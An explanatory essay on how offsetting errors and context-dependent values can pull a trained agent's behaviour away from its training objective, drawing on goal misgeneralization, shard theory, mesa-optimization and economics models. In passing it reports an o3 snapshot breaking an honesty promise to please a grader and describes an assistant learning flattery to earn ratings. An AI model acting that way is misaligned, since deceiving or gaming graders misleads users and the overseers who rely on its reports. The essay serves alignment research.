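# How biases and circumstances can pull an agent's values away from its training objective

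## The claim and the terms it needs

Developers train modern AI systems by choosing a score, letting the system act, and having an automatic procedure adjust its internal numbers, or weights, in whatever direction raises the score. They do not write down what the system should care about. After many adjustments, the system acts in ways that score well. Such a score may be called a reward, loss or metric, and *training objective* here means any of them. An *agent* is any system that chooses actions, whether it steers a character through a video game or writes software on request.

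People who work on AI alignment, which aims to get AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, have worried for years that an agent might come out of training with the wrong goal. An agent's behaviour can also move away from the training objective without the agent ever adopting a definite wrong goal, because it makes errors of judgement and acts differently in different circumstances. In time, its values might move away too.

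### What a score selects

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries things and receives a reward for some of them. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the example of a person who rewards an agent each time it puts trash in a can. The reward strengthens the computations that came before it, such as recognising trash and reaching for it, but it doesn't necessarily produce an agent that wants reward. Training does select for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner points out that it selects just as strongly for anything that reliably goes along with reward.

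A toy case from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, shows how little the score can settle. Pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The reward is for the lamp. An agent that values light and an agent that values pressing buttons will both press the button as often as they can, and they will earn the same score. Hubinger and colleagues write the general relation in two lines:

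$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)]$$

θ stands for the weights, π for the agent's policy (its rule for turning situations into actions), O_base for the training objective and O_mesa for the agent's own objective. O_mesa does not appear in the first expression because training picks weights based on the policy they produce.

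The second expression assumes that the agent does perfectly whatever its objective calls for. Without that assumption, the policy π depends on the agent's values *v*, its errors and limits *b*, and the situation *s*. Training raises the average of the score *R*(π(*v*, *b*, *s*)) over the situations that come up in training, and no term in that average scores *v* by itself.

A *learned value* is something the trained agent tends to bring about for its own sake, whether or not it is part of the objective. A *cognitive bias* is a systematic error in how the agent judges or chooses, measured against its own values. For example, someone who buys lottery tickets to get rich because they overestimate the odds has a bias, but someone who buys them for fun does not. This differs from *statistical bias*, which is the consistent part of a model's error, as opposed to the part that varies from one attempt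 to the next. A *cognitive limit* is a bound on what the agent can perceive, remember, model or plan. A *situational factor* is a feature of the circumstances, such as time pressure or who is asking, that changes how closely the agent's actions follow its values or the objective.

An agent's values can differ from the training objective, as when the agent cares about the button but the reward was for the lamp. Its actions can also differ from its values, because it judges badly or because the situation interferes. Either gap may lead to a *deviation*, an action that serves the training objective less well than another the agent could have taken. The central claim is that the two gaps may cancel out in training. The agent's errors then make up for its misplaced values, so nobody looking at the score notices either one.

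Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist. It wrongly believes that the dirt it cleans up ceases to exist, so it cleans well and scores well. If it later learns that the dirt still exists, it will lose its reason to clean. They call this *suboptimality alignment* and distinguish it from a well-meaning agent making an ordinary mistake. Training selected the robot's mistake because it led to good results. The mistake and the odd goal are *offsetting errors*, departures from the ideal that together give better results than either would alone, and there are formal reasons why training can favour them.

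### A wrong goal, and what that leaves out

The best-known experiments are about agents that, like the robot, have one definite, peculiar goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin. The agents got 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents dodged obstacles as skilfully as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

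That is an *explicit goal error*: the agent represents a goal other than the intended one and pursues it competently. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and define it by behaviour. They compare the probability of the agent's path τ through the new environment under a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward function, p_agt(τ), with its probability under a mixture of "devices", policies that pursue nothing, p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs when the intended reward is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), meaning that the agent mixture explains the path better. The definition does not require finding the goal inside the network. In CoinRun, heading for the tall wall would have explained the results about as well as moving right, and only further experiments favoured moving right.

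Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the error. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level in training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Once the coin moves, running to the end loses points, so training can correct that behavior.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure: the agent loses its competence, and dies or gets stuck, or it stays competent but pursues the wrong thing. An agent whose values are roughly right, and whose mistakes contributed to its good record, fits neither category, because it is competent and has learned no rival goal. One could always make up a reward function that fits its behaviour, but this wouldn't show that it had learned a rival goal, since the same can be done for any object. As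 Hubinger and colleagues remark, even a bottle cap optimises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

Part of the trouble is the assumption that an agent has a single goal. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 as an account of human values, assumes many instead. A *shard* is a learned value that is active in some contexts and inactive in others. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward system responds, strengthening the thoughts that led to the smile, such as telling a joke or deciding to meet up. The result is a friendship shard, which influences decisions only in some settings. The theory was proposed without a precise definition of a shard or a procedure for finding shards in a given network, so it is better as a way of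 thinking than as something to measure.

There is still some small-scale evidence for it. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Across about 5,000 mazes, three measures of distance predicted which it would reach with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing cheese. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was closer in a straight line, even after controlling for the number of steps needed to get there. Mini and colleagues also found eleven internal channels that tracked the cheese, and they could often redirect the network by changing one number in one of them. The distance measures improved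 accuracy by only eleven points, so much of the behavior remains unexplained, and the network is tiny by current standards. Even so, its behavior is clearly too complex to describe as just wanting the corner.

### Baker's argument

Garrett Baker puts these pieces together in a short essay, *Value drift threat models*. Suppose developers train a highly capable AI on measures of helpfulness, and it comes out with "a thousand shards of desire", one of which happens to be exactly the care for humans that everyone hoped for. Is that good enough? Baker thinks not. Set out as premises, the core of the argument runs:

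1. The agent holds many learned values.
2. Training fitted those values together so that jointly they raised a metric.
3. The agent also has biases, and it acts on its values more faithfully in some situations than in others. Training fitted these too, so that they helped to raise the metric.
4. When training ends, the metric stops acting on the agent.
5. So the agent's behaviour may then move away from what the metric favoured, even if one of its values is exactly right.

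Baker then describes several ways this could end in disaster. Most involve *successors*, which are later agents that the first agent builds, trains or turns itself into.

Whether agents hold many values is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) cites work by Gu and colleagues in which leading language models seem to share core values but follow them inconsistently across contexts. This is roughly how we would expect a model with shards to behave. Other evidence suggests that long training favours one broad strategy, working out what is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 during a training run without safety training. They gave copies of each snapshot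 opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. A late snapshot broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, against 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. A toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL* also suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail.

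Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris give a reason for this in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. An agent with a collection of narrow motives does worse on a new kind of task than one that works out what would score well, so each new task strengthens the general motive. They add that if developers use only a few kinds of reward, a few narrow motives may be enough. Højmark and colleagues found it best to treat reward-seeking as something a model shows on a given range of inputs, not as a trait it has or lacks. A shard theorist could accept this, since Baker's "thousand" is a figure of speech and the argument needs only several values that are not all active at once.

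Training fits values to a metric almost by definition, but how tightly it fits them is again an empirical question. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a perfect fit, a "kludge" of motives weighted so that together they earn the highest possible reward, but they do not expect it to occur. For instance, many current models probably finish training without learning some of the cheats that would have raised their scores, because they never happened to try them.

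The claim that training also fits the errors is the distinctive one, and it most needs evidence. Baker writes that the relevant situations "have been strategically set up" so that biases help the metric. This is too strong, because nobody plans it. Training strengthens errors that raise the score and weakens errors that lower it, to the extent that it detects them. Errors that don't affect the score may remain. A newly trained agent should therefore have some biases that are there because they raised the score and others that are left over. Baker's argument applies mainly to the first kind.

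Hubinger and colleagues also argue that the metric stops acting after training, when what the agent does no longer depends on the training objective. This is necessarily true if the weights are frozen. But language models change after release, which is the starting point of *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). A metric can also keep affecting an agent through its beliefs, since a model that tries to please graders may treat a monitor in deployment as another grader. Even a permanent metric wouldn't necessarily help. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal hypothesize that an aligned system will generally drift after enough modifications, even if every modification is selected using a fixed but unreliable metric.

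The conclusion also requires something to change, whether the tasks, the users, what the agent knows or how well it reasons. The essay leaves this premise mostly implicit, but a frozen agent that meets the same situations as before will keep acting the same way. A commenter on Baker's essay makes this point and adds that a rapid and permanent change of environment is enough, with no successor required.

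Even then, only a change in behaviour follows. *Value drift* in the strict sense is a lasting, unplanned change in what an agent or its successors value. Dakara, in a short reference entry on the forum LessWrong, also counts it as value drift when an AI comes to interpret its goals differently as it learns. *Goal drift* is a narrower term for an agent's growing departure from an assigned goal during one long task, with its weights unchanged. Baker notes in reply to a comment that an agent that gets smarter may look from outside as if it cares less and less about its target, while from its own point of view its goals haven't changed and it is only getting better at what it was already doing. His five premises give a reason to expect deviations, but they don't show that those deviations amount to value drift.

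### An invented coding assistant

The example here is an invented coding assistant, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. It values correct code, but it has a bias to assume the code is right and stop checking once the tests pass. It also responds to a situational factor, which is whether the user sounds like an expert. If so, it checks the code again even after the tests pass.

The assistant's training objective deducts one point for every faulty program the assistant delivers and a hundredth of a point for every re-check, because computing time costs money. The assistant does not care about computing time, so its values already differ from the objective, though not in any sinister way.

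In training, 20 of every 100 first drafts contain a bug. Half the tasks come from users who sound like experts. These tasks are harder, and their tests catch only 80% of the bugs. The tests for the other half catch 98%. The assistant fixes the bugs the tests catch, and a re-check finds the rest.

| What the assistant does after the tests pass | Points lost per 100 training tasks |
|---|---|
| Re-checks everything once | 1.0 |
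| Never re-checks | 2.2 |
| Re-checks everything once, and experts' code a second time | 1.5 |
| Re-checks experts' code only | 0.7 |

Stopping when the tests pass and taking extra care for experts each make the assistant do worse in training if it has only one of these habits. An assistant with both does better than one with neither, so training settles on the pair. The resulting assistant stops because it believes it has finished, and it has no interest in saving computing time. Its developers see that it writes sound code and mistake its stopping for sensible thrift.

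The developers then release the assistant to the public. Most of its users run small businesses and have never programmed, and the tests they supply catch half the bugs. One of them asks for a script to issue refunds. Because the tests pass and the user does not sound like an expert, the assistant does not re-check the script, which pays some customers twice. Over 100 such jobs, the assistant delivers 10 faulty programs. In training, the same habits let through 0.4 faulty programs per 100 tasks from users who did not sound like experts. If the assistant re-checked everything, it would now lose one point instead of ten.

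The agent's values, bias and response to experts have not changed since the last day of training. If someone shows it the refund bug, it will fix the bug, because it does care whether the code is right. Adding some beginners whose tests cover little to the training tasks would make the habit lose points, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun. But the developers would first have to suspect the habit, and the training score gave them no reason to.

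## Why training can favour errors that offset each other

The coding assistant's numbers are invented, and someone free to choose the numbers can make almost any two bad habits work better than none. But the same pattern appears in simulations of simple learning agents and in mathematical models of how evolution shaped human judgement. Both start from an agent that falls short of the ideal in one respect. The best settings for the rest of the agent are then often not the ideal ones. Economists call this the theory of the second best, from work Lipsey and Lancaster published in 1956.

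### Limited agents can do better with a different goal

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, found that when an agent such as a robot has cognitive limits, its designers can often get more of what they want by giving it a goal that differs from their own.

They keep two scores apart. The designer's reward measures what the designer wants done. The agent's internal reward is what the agent itself tries to maximise. Turner's warning that reward need not become an agent's goal has little force here, because most of these agents choose every action by planning for their internal reward. In the notation used earlier for values *v*, limits *b* and situations *s*, the designer holds *b* fixed and looks for

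$$v^*(b) = \arg\max_v \; \mathbb{E}_s\,[R(\pi(v, b, s))]$$

where *R* is the designer's reward and *v* the internal one. If the best *v* differs from *R*, the agent serves the designer better by wanting something else.

Two of their five experiments involve a simulated bird on a nine-square grid whose three rows are dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the far end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

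In one version, the bird can see the worm only when standing on it, and it keeps no record of which corridors it has checked since its last meal. It learns a model of its world from experience and plans as far ahead as that model allows. Sorg and colleagues gave it internal rewards that mixed eating with novelty. The novelty reward for each action is 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. They then searched for the mixture that led the bird to eat the most worms. The results are averages over 200 runs of 200,000 steps.

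| Agent | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 |
| Wants only to eat | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 |
| Has the best internal reward | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 |
| Unbounded: keeps track of where it has looked | – | – | 0.1153 |

The bird that shares the designer's goal eats about one worm every 116,000 steps, far fewer than a bird that wanders at random. Singh, Lewis and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment and explain why in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. The bird's model predicts food wherever the bird has found food before, so the bird gets stuck. In their version, it eats an average of 1.1 worms in a life of 10,000 steps. The bird that mostly wants novelty has the same faulty model, but it gets bored and moves on, and it eats about 409.

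Engineers often add bonuses called shaping rewards, which speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Singh and colleagues point out that these could not help the bird, because if its only goal is to eat, the best plan it can make is the one that gets it stuck. It needs a truly different goal, and it needs to keep that goal for its whole life.

Agents with different limits need different goals. In another experiment by Sorg and colleagues, the bird cannot tell apart two squares inside a dark room. A bird that wants only to eat keeps entering and leaving the room on the same side, expecting to sometimes come out on the other, and eats 0.0138 worms per step. The best internal reward in this experiment includes a strong dislike of places where the bird's predictions fail. With this reward, the bird walks around the room and eats 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the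 best agent that avoids the room.

Sorg and colleagues then moved that same internal reward, unchanged, to a world in which a giant fan blows the bird away from the worm. The bird ate 0.0782 worms per step with this reward, compared with 0.0335 with a reward for eating alone. So a goal that makes up for a limit can keep working when the surroundings change, as long as the agent still has the limit and the limit causes the same kind of trouble.

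The closest thing to a test of what happens when the limit is removed is an experiment in which the bird can see the worm but can plan only a certain number of steps ahead. From the worst starting point, it needs to plan eight steps. At planning depths from one to seven, some taste for novelty usually helped a great deal, at some depths as much as two more steps of planning would have. At depths of eight or more, the advantage disappeared, because a bird that wants only to eat already behaves perfectly. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, the less limited the available agents are, the less there is to gain from giving them a different goal.

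However, they searched for a new internal reward at every planning depth, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to an agent that gains an ability and keeps its old goal. We can guess from the weights in the table. Suppose the novelty-loving bird suddenly becomes able to see the worm, and still counts novelty by place. Eating a worm earns it 0.147. Repeating an action from four steps ago earns 0.989 × (1 − 1/4) = 0.742, while repeating one it last took twenty steps ago earns 0.989 × (1 − 1/20) = 0.940. The difference of 0.198 is larger than the reward for eating a worm. A full plan would also count later steps, but the bird would often have reason to take the less familiar route and leave a worm it could see for later.

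It would probably still eat plenty of worms, perhaps more than before, since its wandering would take it past them. But it would eat fewer than it now could, because it would still be pursuing a goal that someone chose to suit a limit it no longer has. This is an inference that Sorg and colleagues did not test.

### Natural selection in the designer's place

Natural selection can search blindly for the best goal, as a designer does deliberately. Singh and colleagues built their simulations to imitate natural selection, with evolutionary fitness in place of the designer's reward. In one simulation, an agent lives in a world with two boxes. A closed box may contain food, which the agent can get only by opening the box and eating at the next step. In one condition, there is no food during the first half of the agent's life.

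The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one in that condition made a half-open box, even an empty one, more rewarding than most other states in which the agent was hungry. Agents with this reward spent the foodless half of their lives running between the boxes and opening them, so they were ready when food appeared. In the sense that matters for their behaviour, these agents liked opening boxes, as an observer would have said.

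Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, treat the human version of the question mathematically. Evolution favours people who leave descendants, so why do people want food and sex for their own sake, instead of wanting descendants and working out the rest? In their model, an agent gets a chance to eat. Eating changes its chance of success (surviving to reproduce, say) by a true amount Δ, which is negative if the food is too dangerous to get. The agent has only an impression of this amount, δ. It gets one unit of satisfaction from success and *u* units from the act of eating, so it eats when *u* + δ is above zero. The best *u* for evolutionary purposes satisfies

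$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \delta = -u] = 0$$

In words, the agent should be undecided exactly when eating actually makes no difference on average. If it is right whenever it thinks eating makes no difference, the best *u* is zero, because a liking for food itself would only make its choices worse.

Suppose instead that the agent's impressions are inaccurate, and the true effect averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. Eating then breaks even when the agent thinks it will lower its chances by 0.2, so the best *u* is 0.2. The liking exactly makes up for the misjudgement when the decision is close. But if someone gave this agent accurate impressions and left the liking in place, it would eat food that cut its chance of success by up to 0.2.

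Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution can adjust preferences more easily than it can correct beliefs. Small mutations can make people like carrots a little more or less, and selection will keep whatever level works, however complicated the reasons. Inborn knowledge of vitamin A and what it does for the body would take vastly more trial and error. Samuelson and Swinkels also show that the problem of mistaken beliefs remains even if evolution picks the best possible rule for forming beliefs, as long as the agent has to apply one rule to information of varying quality.

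The same reasoning can produce values that depend on context. An early human might have had good information about the dangers of a hunting trip but very little about the chance of famine next year. It would then be adaptive to trust the person's own judgement about whether to go hunting, but to override it when a steak was already at hand. One way to override it is to make leaving a steak uneaten painful. Samuelson and Swinkels think this is how temptation works, and why cashews are harder to resist on the table than in the pantry. The result looks much like a shard, and it is active when the agent's beliefs are least reliable.

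Such values can also be hard to change by argument. Samuelson and Swinkels ask why so many people fear snakes but not mushrooms, when either can be deadly. They answer that someone who wrongly thinks a swamp is safe may cross it hundreds of times without trouble and then die, whereas someone who is wrong about a mushroom will most likely get sick first and learn from it. It is therefore useful for a fear of snakes to persist even when the person hears that a particular snake is harmless. A value that compensates for bad beliefs is useful because it doesn't depend on them, so it may also stay the same when the beliefs improve.

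### Two biases that cancel

In each pair so far, one half has been a goal, but two distortions of judgement can also offset each other. According to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles, people respond less and less to each further unit they gain or lose. They also treat small probabilities as larger than they are, and large ones as smaller. Herold and Netzer (2023), in *Second-best probability weighting*, propose that the misjudged probabilities make up for the weakening response to larger gains and losses.

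They consider a gamble that pays *x* with probability *p* and otherwise costs *y*. Write *q* = *p*/(1 − *p*) for the relative odds of winning. The gamble has a positive expected value when *q* is greater than *y*/*x*. But a person who feels a sum *z* as *v*(*z*), and perceives the odds *q* as η(*q*), follows a different rule:

$$\text{accept if} \quad \eta(q) \;\ge\; \frac{v(y)}{v(x)}$$

If *v* distorts the right-hand side, it may help for η to distort the left-hand side too. Suppose the person feels gains and losses as their square roots, and also perceives relative odds as their square root. A gamble with a 10% chance of winning 100 and a 90% chance of losing 10 is worth 10 − 9 = +1 on average, so the person should accept it. The true odds of winning are 1/9, or 0.111, but the person perceives them as 0.333, as if the 10% chance were 25%. If the loss is 20 instead, the gamble is worth 10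 − 18 = −8 on average, so the person should refuse it.

| Person's distortions | Lose 10 (worth +1) | Lose 20 (worth −8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 against 0.100: accepts | 0.111 against 0.200: refuses |
| Payoffs only | 0.111 against 0.316: **wrongly refuses** | 0.111 against 0.447: refuses |
| Payoffs and odds | 0.333 against 0.316: accepts | 0.333 against 0.447: refuses |
| Odds only | 0.333 against 0.100: accepts | 0.333 against 0.200: **wrongly accepts** |

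The person with both distortions chooses exactly as well as the person with neither. If a teacher corrects only the first person's feeling for money, that person will then accept bets worth −8. Herold and Netzer warn against this sort of help because some economists have proposed teaching people to see probabilities correctly.

The distortions run in opposite directions for a general reason. Mistakes are most likely with gambles that nearly break even. Among these, a small chance of winning goes with a large prize, and a person with a muted response to payoffs undervalues large prizes the most. If that person saw the odds correctly, they would sometimes refuse good long shots but never accept bad ones, so exaggerating small odds helps. Herold and Netzer prove that the best perception of odds exaggerates small ones and plays down large ones, whatever mix of gambles the person meets, provided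 that the person feels gains and losses equally strongly. If the person feels losses more strongly, the best perception is also tilted towards optimism.

However, the distortions cancel completely only when the person feels both gains and losses as the same power of their size, as in the square-root case. Otherwise, having both distortions is better than having muted payoffs alone, but worse than having no distortion. The gap can be tiny. In one example with two possible gains and two possible losses, a person with square-root feelings and the best-fitting perception of probability earned 0.2707, while a perfect chooser earned 0.2714.

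None of this shows that human biases arose this way. If they did, people with a more distorted sense of payoffs should also tend to have a more distorted sense of probability. Using published estimates for 45 countries, Herold and Netzer find a correlation of about 0.23 for gains and 0.02 for losses. In two small laboratory studies, the correlation is close to zero. They call the country figures promising, but this is thin support for the history they propose. Whatever the origin of human biases, the mathematics still shows that a process that scores only choices does not favour accurate judgement over errors that cancel out.

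### How a patch becomes permanent

A process that improves an agent in small steps can produce a pair of offsetting errors and then fail to remove them. *Kludged* (Ely, 2011) defines a kludge as a small adaptation that compensates for a design flaw without removing it. (Mallen and Shlegeris use the word more loosely.) In Ely's model of evolution, kludges can accumulate so that behaviour remains suboptimal forever, even though arbitrarily large innovations keep occurring.

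Herold and Netzer explain the result by noting that small improvements that leave the rest of the organism unchanged are far more likely than a complete redesign. If a gambler's feeling for payoffs is muted but their sense of the odds is accurate, slightly exaggerating small odds is an improvement, and selection will keep it. Once the exaggeration is fully in place, any change to the feeling for payoffs alone makes things worse. Removing both errors takes two changes at once, and in a complex organism it may take hundreds.

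### Does gradient descent do the same?

Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights, changes all of them slightly at each step. Hubinger and colleagues argue that it too can favour useful errors. The cleaning robot that believes dirt ceases to exist is their simplest case of suboptimality alignment, but they think another may be more realistic. In this case, an agent can reach its own goal by a simple strategy, which happens to serve the training objective, or by a complicated one, which doesn't. At first the agent knows only the simple strategy. For example, an assistant that wants high ratings might start by earning them with good work, and discover flattery later. Its early good work doesn't require a false belief, because it simply hasn't thought of flattery yet.

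Hubinger and colleagues' argument about the order in which abilities develop resembles Ely's. Gradient descent changes each weight according to what would help if all the other weights stayed as they are. It therefore doesn't strengthen a component that is useful only in combination with others until those others exist. To pursue the training objective, an agent has to model how its actions affect various proxies (things that usually go along with the objective) and how the proxies affect the objective. To pursue the proxies, it needs only the first model. So Hubinger and colleagues expect agents to become good at pursuing proxies first, and perhaps to pursue the objective later.

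Proxies also reduce how much an agent has to reason. A child who dislikes pain needs little reasoning to avoid stubbing its toe. If it cared only about spreading its genes, it would first have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of having children twenty years later.

Some evidence suggests that gradient methods can find goals that suit an agent's limits. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, used a gradient method to adjust agents' internal reward functions while the agents were running, and improved those functions for agents with various kinds of limits. So finding such goals does not require exhaustive search or blind mutation. But their method improves a reward function that is separate from the rest of the agent. An ordinary neural network has no part designated to hold its values, and training can change its limits as well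 as its goal.

Some of the biology doesn't apply to training. According to Hubinger and colleagues, people care about food and pain instead of genes partly because evolution had to specify the brain through DNA, and early humans couldn't see or hear any evidence that genes existed. An agent that cared about its genes would have needed an inborn idea of them. Training, by contrast, sets a network's weights directly, and a language model can read a great deal about what its developers want. Training also has no obvious counterpart to evolutionary models that depend on sexual reproduction, in which the advantages of a mutant free of both biases are diluted among its descendants.

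Ely's contrast between small patches and large redesigns also needs care. Gradient descent takes small steps, but it moves every weight at once, so it could in principle remove both halves of a pair together. Would it? The gambler gives a case simple enough to calculate. Let the person feel a sum *z* as *z* to the power α and perceive odds *q* as *q* to the power β. The rule for accepting a gamble becomes

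$$q^{\beta} \ge \left(\frac{y}{x}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad q^{\beta/\alpha} \ge \frac{y}{x}$$

The person's choices depend only on the ratio β/α and are perfect whenever α and β are equal. Suppose the person starts with muted payoffs (α = 0.5) and an accurate sense of odds (β = 1), and gradient steps adjust both numbers to raise the average winnings. Each step raises α and lowers β. Because the winnings depend only on the ratio, very small steps leave α² + β² unchanged at 1.25. The steps stop when the two numbers meet at about 0.79.

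Training began with an agent that had one distortion and judged odds perfectly. It corrected part of that distortion and introduced a second one, so the agent now judges a 10% chance to be 15%. The agent's choices can't be improved, so more training on the same score won't change it. Ely's organisms get stuck on the way to something better, but gradient descent didn't get stuck here. It spread the correction over everything that could help, including the agent's accurate judgement of odds. This calculation has only two adjustable numbers, so it doesn't show how often the same thing happens among billions of weights. It does show that training can still produce offsetting errors when it moves all the weights at once.

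### Would enough training remove the errors?

Much of the work just described supports the objection that errors like these may not survive now that developers train very capable systems for a very long time. The novelty-loving bird loses its advantage once it can plan eight steps ahead. Singh and colleagues concede that the plain reward would be sufficient if their agents could learn for long enough in an unchanging world, using a method sure to find the best behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues find it plausible that, with enough training in varied environments, an agent will eventually have to represent the training objective in full.

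The objection has more merit than this, because an error that offsets another should not outlast it while training continues. If the bird learned during training to keep track of where it had looked, its taste for novelty would start to make it find fewer worms. Training that could adjust this taste would then weaken it as the bird's tracking improved. So an agent that becomes more capable during training doesn't end up like the bird that gains sight and keeps its old goal.

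All of this depends on the errors lowering the score. The pair of exponents at 0.79 doesn't lower it at all, so no amount of training on those gambles will change the pair. In Herold and Netzer's richer example, the pair lowers the score by about a quarter of one percent. Training would then favour removing it, but only weakly, and might produce larger gains elsewhere for a long time. A pair lowers the score substantially when a task keeps the two errors from cancelling. For the coding assistant, that would be a job from a beginner whose tests catch little. The objection is therefore much stronger for varied training than for training that is only long.

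Some limits do not shrink as agents become more capable. Many training objectives, including the coding assistant's, penalise the use of time or computation. Hubinger and colleagues note that such a penalty can favour an agent that pursues proxies, even where an agent with the right goal would score better without the penalty. Developers also tend to give more capable agents harder tasks. The bird's results depended on its planning depth relative to the distance to the worm, and a different goal helped most when the bird was moderately limited. An agent whose tasks get harder as its abilities grow could stay in that middle range indefinitely.

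The objection is stronger when applied to false beliefs about the world. Hubinger and colleagues observe that if developers train one part of a system purely to predict, training will favour accurate predictions there even when a mistaken one would have led to better behaviour. Similarly, language models learn to predict text before they are trained to carry out tasks. A model that believed dirt ceased to exist when someone swept it up would predict text badly, so it would probably lose that belief before it had any cleaning to do. Predicting text also means predicting people's mistakes, so this stage may not remove every false belief. Still, the order of training suggests that in language models the errors most likely to offset others are habits that form while the model learns to do tasks, such as when to stop checking, rather than crude errors of fact.

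Even if training removed every error, the agent's values might remain wrong. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish an agent that has adopted the training objective as its own goal from one that knows the objective and pursues it only as a means to something else. The late snapshots of o3 that followed whatever they believed the grader rewarded may be closer to the second kind. Such an agent's good record would come from good judgement about what scores well rather than from bad judgement.

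*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, an essay on the 2019 paper, makes a more general reply. It treats the paper's arguments as illustrations of how an agent could come to have the wrong goal, so that refuting one of them doesn't show that the goal will be right. That is fair, but illustrations also don't show that a wrong goal is likely. The bird simulations use tiny grids, and the gamblers are hypothetical. These examples show that offsetting errors can be the best available outcome of training, but not how common such errors are in large networks.

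The objection also overlooks that agents often gain abilities after training ends. After release, developers may give an agent more time to think, better tools or a memory of earlier jobs without retraining it. Each of these changes can remove a limit that the agent's values or habits had adapted to. For example, an assistant that learned to guess because it never had time to look things up may keep guessing when it has enough time.

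## Telling a bias from a value

An assistant that keeps guessing when it has time to look things up may have a bad habit, or it may not care much about being right. More time and better tools might fix a bad habit, but they won't make the assistant care. It is hard to tell which explanation is correct because observers usually infer an agent's values from its behaviour. To do that, they need to know which actions are errors, and a bias is an error only relative to the values they are trying to infer.

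In an interview for *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), the researcher Owain Evans describes someone who promises to clean the house but goes to a party after a last-minute invitation. The choice may reflect a bias, or the person may value living for the moment.

### One behaviour, four explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into two parts. A reward function *R* gives a number to each action in each situation. Here it stands for what the agent itself wants, not for the training score. A planner *p* turns the reward function into a policy π, and it contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and limits. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits an agent's behaviour if

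$$p(R) = \pi$$

Once the tests pass, the invented coding assistant re-checks code for users who sound like experts and delivers it at once to everyone else. At least four pairs fit this behaviour perfectly.

| Explanation | Reward for re-checking (experts / others) | Reward for delivering at once (experts / others) | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
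| Perverse | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Ignores reward, re-checks for experts and delivers to others |
| Biased | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | Takes the highest reward for experts, but stops for others when the tests pass |

The rational assistant wants experts to get careful work and everyone else to get fast work. The perverse one hates everything it does. The biased one is the assistant described earlier, which wants all its code to be correct. Someone who wanted to help the assistant get what it wants should change nothing if it is rational, make it neglect the experts and take care with everyone else if it is perverse, and make it re-check everything if it is biased.

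Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This is because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the observed policy. More observation does not help, since they already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation. They also draw on a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a helper does without knowing the agent's reward function, its choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

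### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

The perverse and indifferent explanations look contrived, so it is natural to prefer something simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing, and they argue that this preference fails:

1. Running *p* on *R* produces the behaviour. So a program for any fitting pair becomes a program for the behaviour with a few more lines, and no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
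2. A few lines also turn a program for the behaviour into the indifferent pair, or into a rational agent whose only wish is to do exactly what it does. These empty explanations are therefore close to the simplest available.
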